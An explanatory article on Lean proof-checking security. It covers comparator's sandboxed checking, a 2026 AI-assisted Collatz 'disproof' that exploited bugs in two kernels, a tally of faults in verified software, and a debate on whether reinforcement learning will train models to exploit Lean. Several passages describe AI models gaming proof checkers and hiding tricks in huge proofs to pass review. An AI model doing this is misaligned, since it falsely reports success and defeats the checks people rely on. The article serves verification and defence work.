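Comparator separates the kernel from the untrusted code. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the trusted person's file, called the challenge, states the theorem without a proof, and the untrusted file, called the solution, repeats the theorem and proves it. The trusted person also lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox.
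2. It exports the resulting definitions, theorems and proofs to a plain data format.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. Any metaprograms in the solution run here, inside the sandbox.
4. It compares the two exports. The theorem must be the same, and so must every definition it uses. A solution therefore can't change the meaning of "plus" and then prove an easier statement.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
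6. It passes the exported proof to a fresh copy of Lean's kernel. If the user has asked for a second opinion, an external checker called nanoda, written separately in Rust, must accept it too.

The export matters because it contains only data, with no code to run. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files, which go straight into memory and could contain an attack.

The procedure requires a secure sandbox, at least one correct kernel, and a computer on which nobody has already compiled the solution, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file.

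Comparator also can't assess definitions that the challenge leaves to the solver. Suppose the solver must define an answer, intended to be "true" or "false", and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The solver could define the answer as the hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Lean's guidance therefore calls for a further check of such definitions, possibly by a person. When a model writes both a function and its proof, the function needs the same check because it is also a definition.

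### A disproof that passed two kernels

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which remains open, is that the halving and tripling rule in one of Almeida and colleagues' tasks eventually takes every starting number to 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof without extra axioms.

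Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel fault. Extracts from the Lean project's own account, reposted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describe the two unrelated bugs involved. Lean's kernel skipped a check when processing certain complicated data types. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. Kumar's proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda accepted. Somebody else had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, about a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

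Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the fault could be exploited even through comparator, and urged users to update both kernels. The developers had proposed a fix within an hour of the report.

Brossard (2026) concluded in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a second checker had not been enough against this flaw. The Lean project replied that separate kernels still help, because the attack needed a bug in each. Both are right, because an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but an attacker who knows both bugs can write a proof that does.

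Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these data types was a translation of the official code. That part was therefore not independent of the kernel, even though it was written in a different language.

Brossard also quotes de Moura's reaction: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." De Moura expected more cases. In August, Lean (2026) listed 12 changes to the kernel and related code in version 4.33.0. Five fixed soundness faults, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five faults affected comparator users who relied on Lean's kernel alone.

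Separate kernels can also reveal faults before anyone exploits them. The Lean project invites developers to submit checkers to the Lean Kernel Arena, since a disagreement between two checkers can reveal a bug that neither would catch alone. Someone still has to interpret each disagreement. In January, Breitner and Hanson (2026) discussed a kind of declaration that nanoda had accepted but the official kernel rejects. Breitner called the case borderline because nobody could use it to prove a false statement.

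### Where the faults were, and what a count can't show

The table groups the faults by the layer in which they lay:

| Layer | Faults | How people found them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or proof | Some of the 16 in the distributed systems; four in libcrux | Code review, testing and an audit |
| Unverified surrounding code | CompCert's front end; the shim layers of the distributed systems; lean-zip's archive parser; nine in libcrux and hpke-rs | Random programs, code review, fuzzing and an audit |
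| Verification tools | Some of the 16 in the distributed systems | Code review and testing |
| Compiler or runtime | Lean's buffer overflow; Lean's text function | Fuzzing by an AI agent; code review with an AI model |
| Kernel | Hanson's in January; five fixed in Lean 4.33.0 | People, in some cases with AI models |

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because researchers chose which programs to attack and often looked where they expected faults. People are also more likely to publish successful attacks, so there is no count of verified programs in which an attack found no fault.

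The 105.8 million runs of lean-zip don't provide a rate either. They would put the rate of memory errors in the verified code below about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence, only if they were a random sample of normal use. Fuzzers deliberately generate malformed files, which represent neither normal use nor a clever attacker's inputs. Similarly, the many kernel fixes in summer 2026 may only mean that more people were searching with better models.

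It is also hard to tell how much the proofs helped. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three systems they studied and contrasted this with the known bugs in unverified distributed systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other methods using the same resources. A team that spent years on testing instead of proofs might also have removed most of its protocol bugs. The CompCert results come closest to such a comparison, but they don't equalise resources either. Kobeissi's study can't answer the question because it compared two verified libraries.

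### Whether Lean can withstand a model trained to beat it

Proof assistants were developed for users who wanted valid proofs. AI companies now have a reason to reward models during training whenever Lean accepts a proof, and a model trained this way might learn to exploit the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* presents the dispute as a $256 bet between its two writers, Max and Thomas.

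Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers take an interest in it but need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw could come from a bug in Lean or from a theorem that doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

Max argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has consistently produced models that cheat, and sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. OpenAI reported several soundness faults to Lean's developers, and Max says it is unclear whether people searched for all of them or whether models found some while cheating during training. Max also draws on experience in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips. A proof assistant that runs on ordinary computers has the same weaknesses.

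Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, agrees that more soundness faults will appear and that models will exploit them, but doubts that experts would be fooled for long. An invalid proof would have to look normal in every tool they might use, and most tricks work against only some tools. For example, if the faulty data type from the Collatz disproof is written as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Comparator also exports a file that experts can examine without running any of the attacker's code.

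The Collatz case partly supports each of them. Kumar's proof passed both kernels, and it took three days for someone to identify the kernel fault. But Kumar wasn't trying to deceive anyone for long, and Max accepts that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see it was cheating.

A proof's size may do more to hide a trick than the trick's cleverness. Thomas worries most about a small trick inside an enormous proof. Trail of Bits notes that Anthropic's genuine proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, far more than a group of experts could read in two days. The experts would have to rely on automated searches for suspicious code.

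Better kernels could reduce the need for such searches. Verifying a kernel would rule out many programming mistakes, and translating complicated data types into simpler ones would leave less room for kernel errors, but neither approach is ready. Lean4Lean's proof is still incomplete for nested data types, the same area as the fault exposed by the Collatz disproof.

Thomas's argument also depends on people being interested enough to examine a proof. Experts will look at a claimed solution to a famous problem within hours, but probably nobody will spend two days examining the proof of a payroll program. During training, a model may submit far more proofs than people can inspect, and each accepted trick makes similar tricks more likely. Automated checks of those proofs have to work without help from the Lean community.
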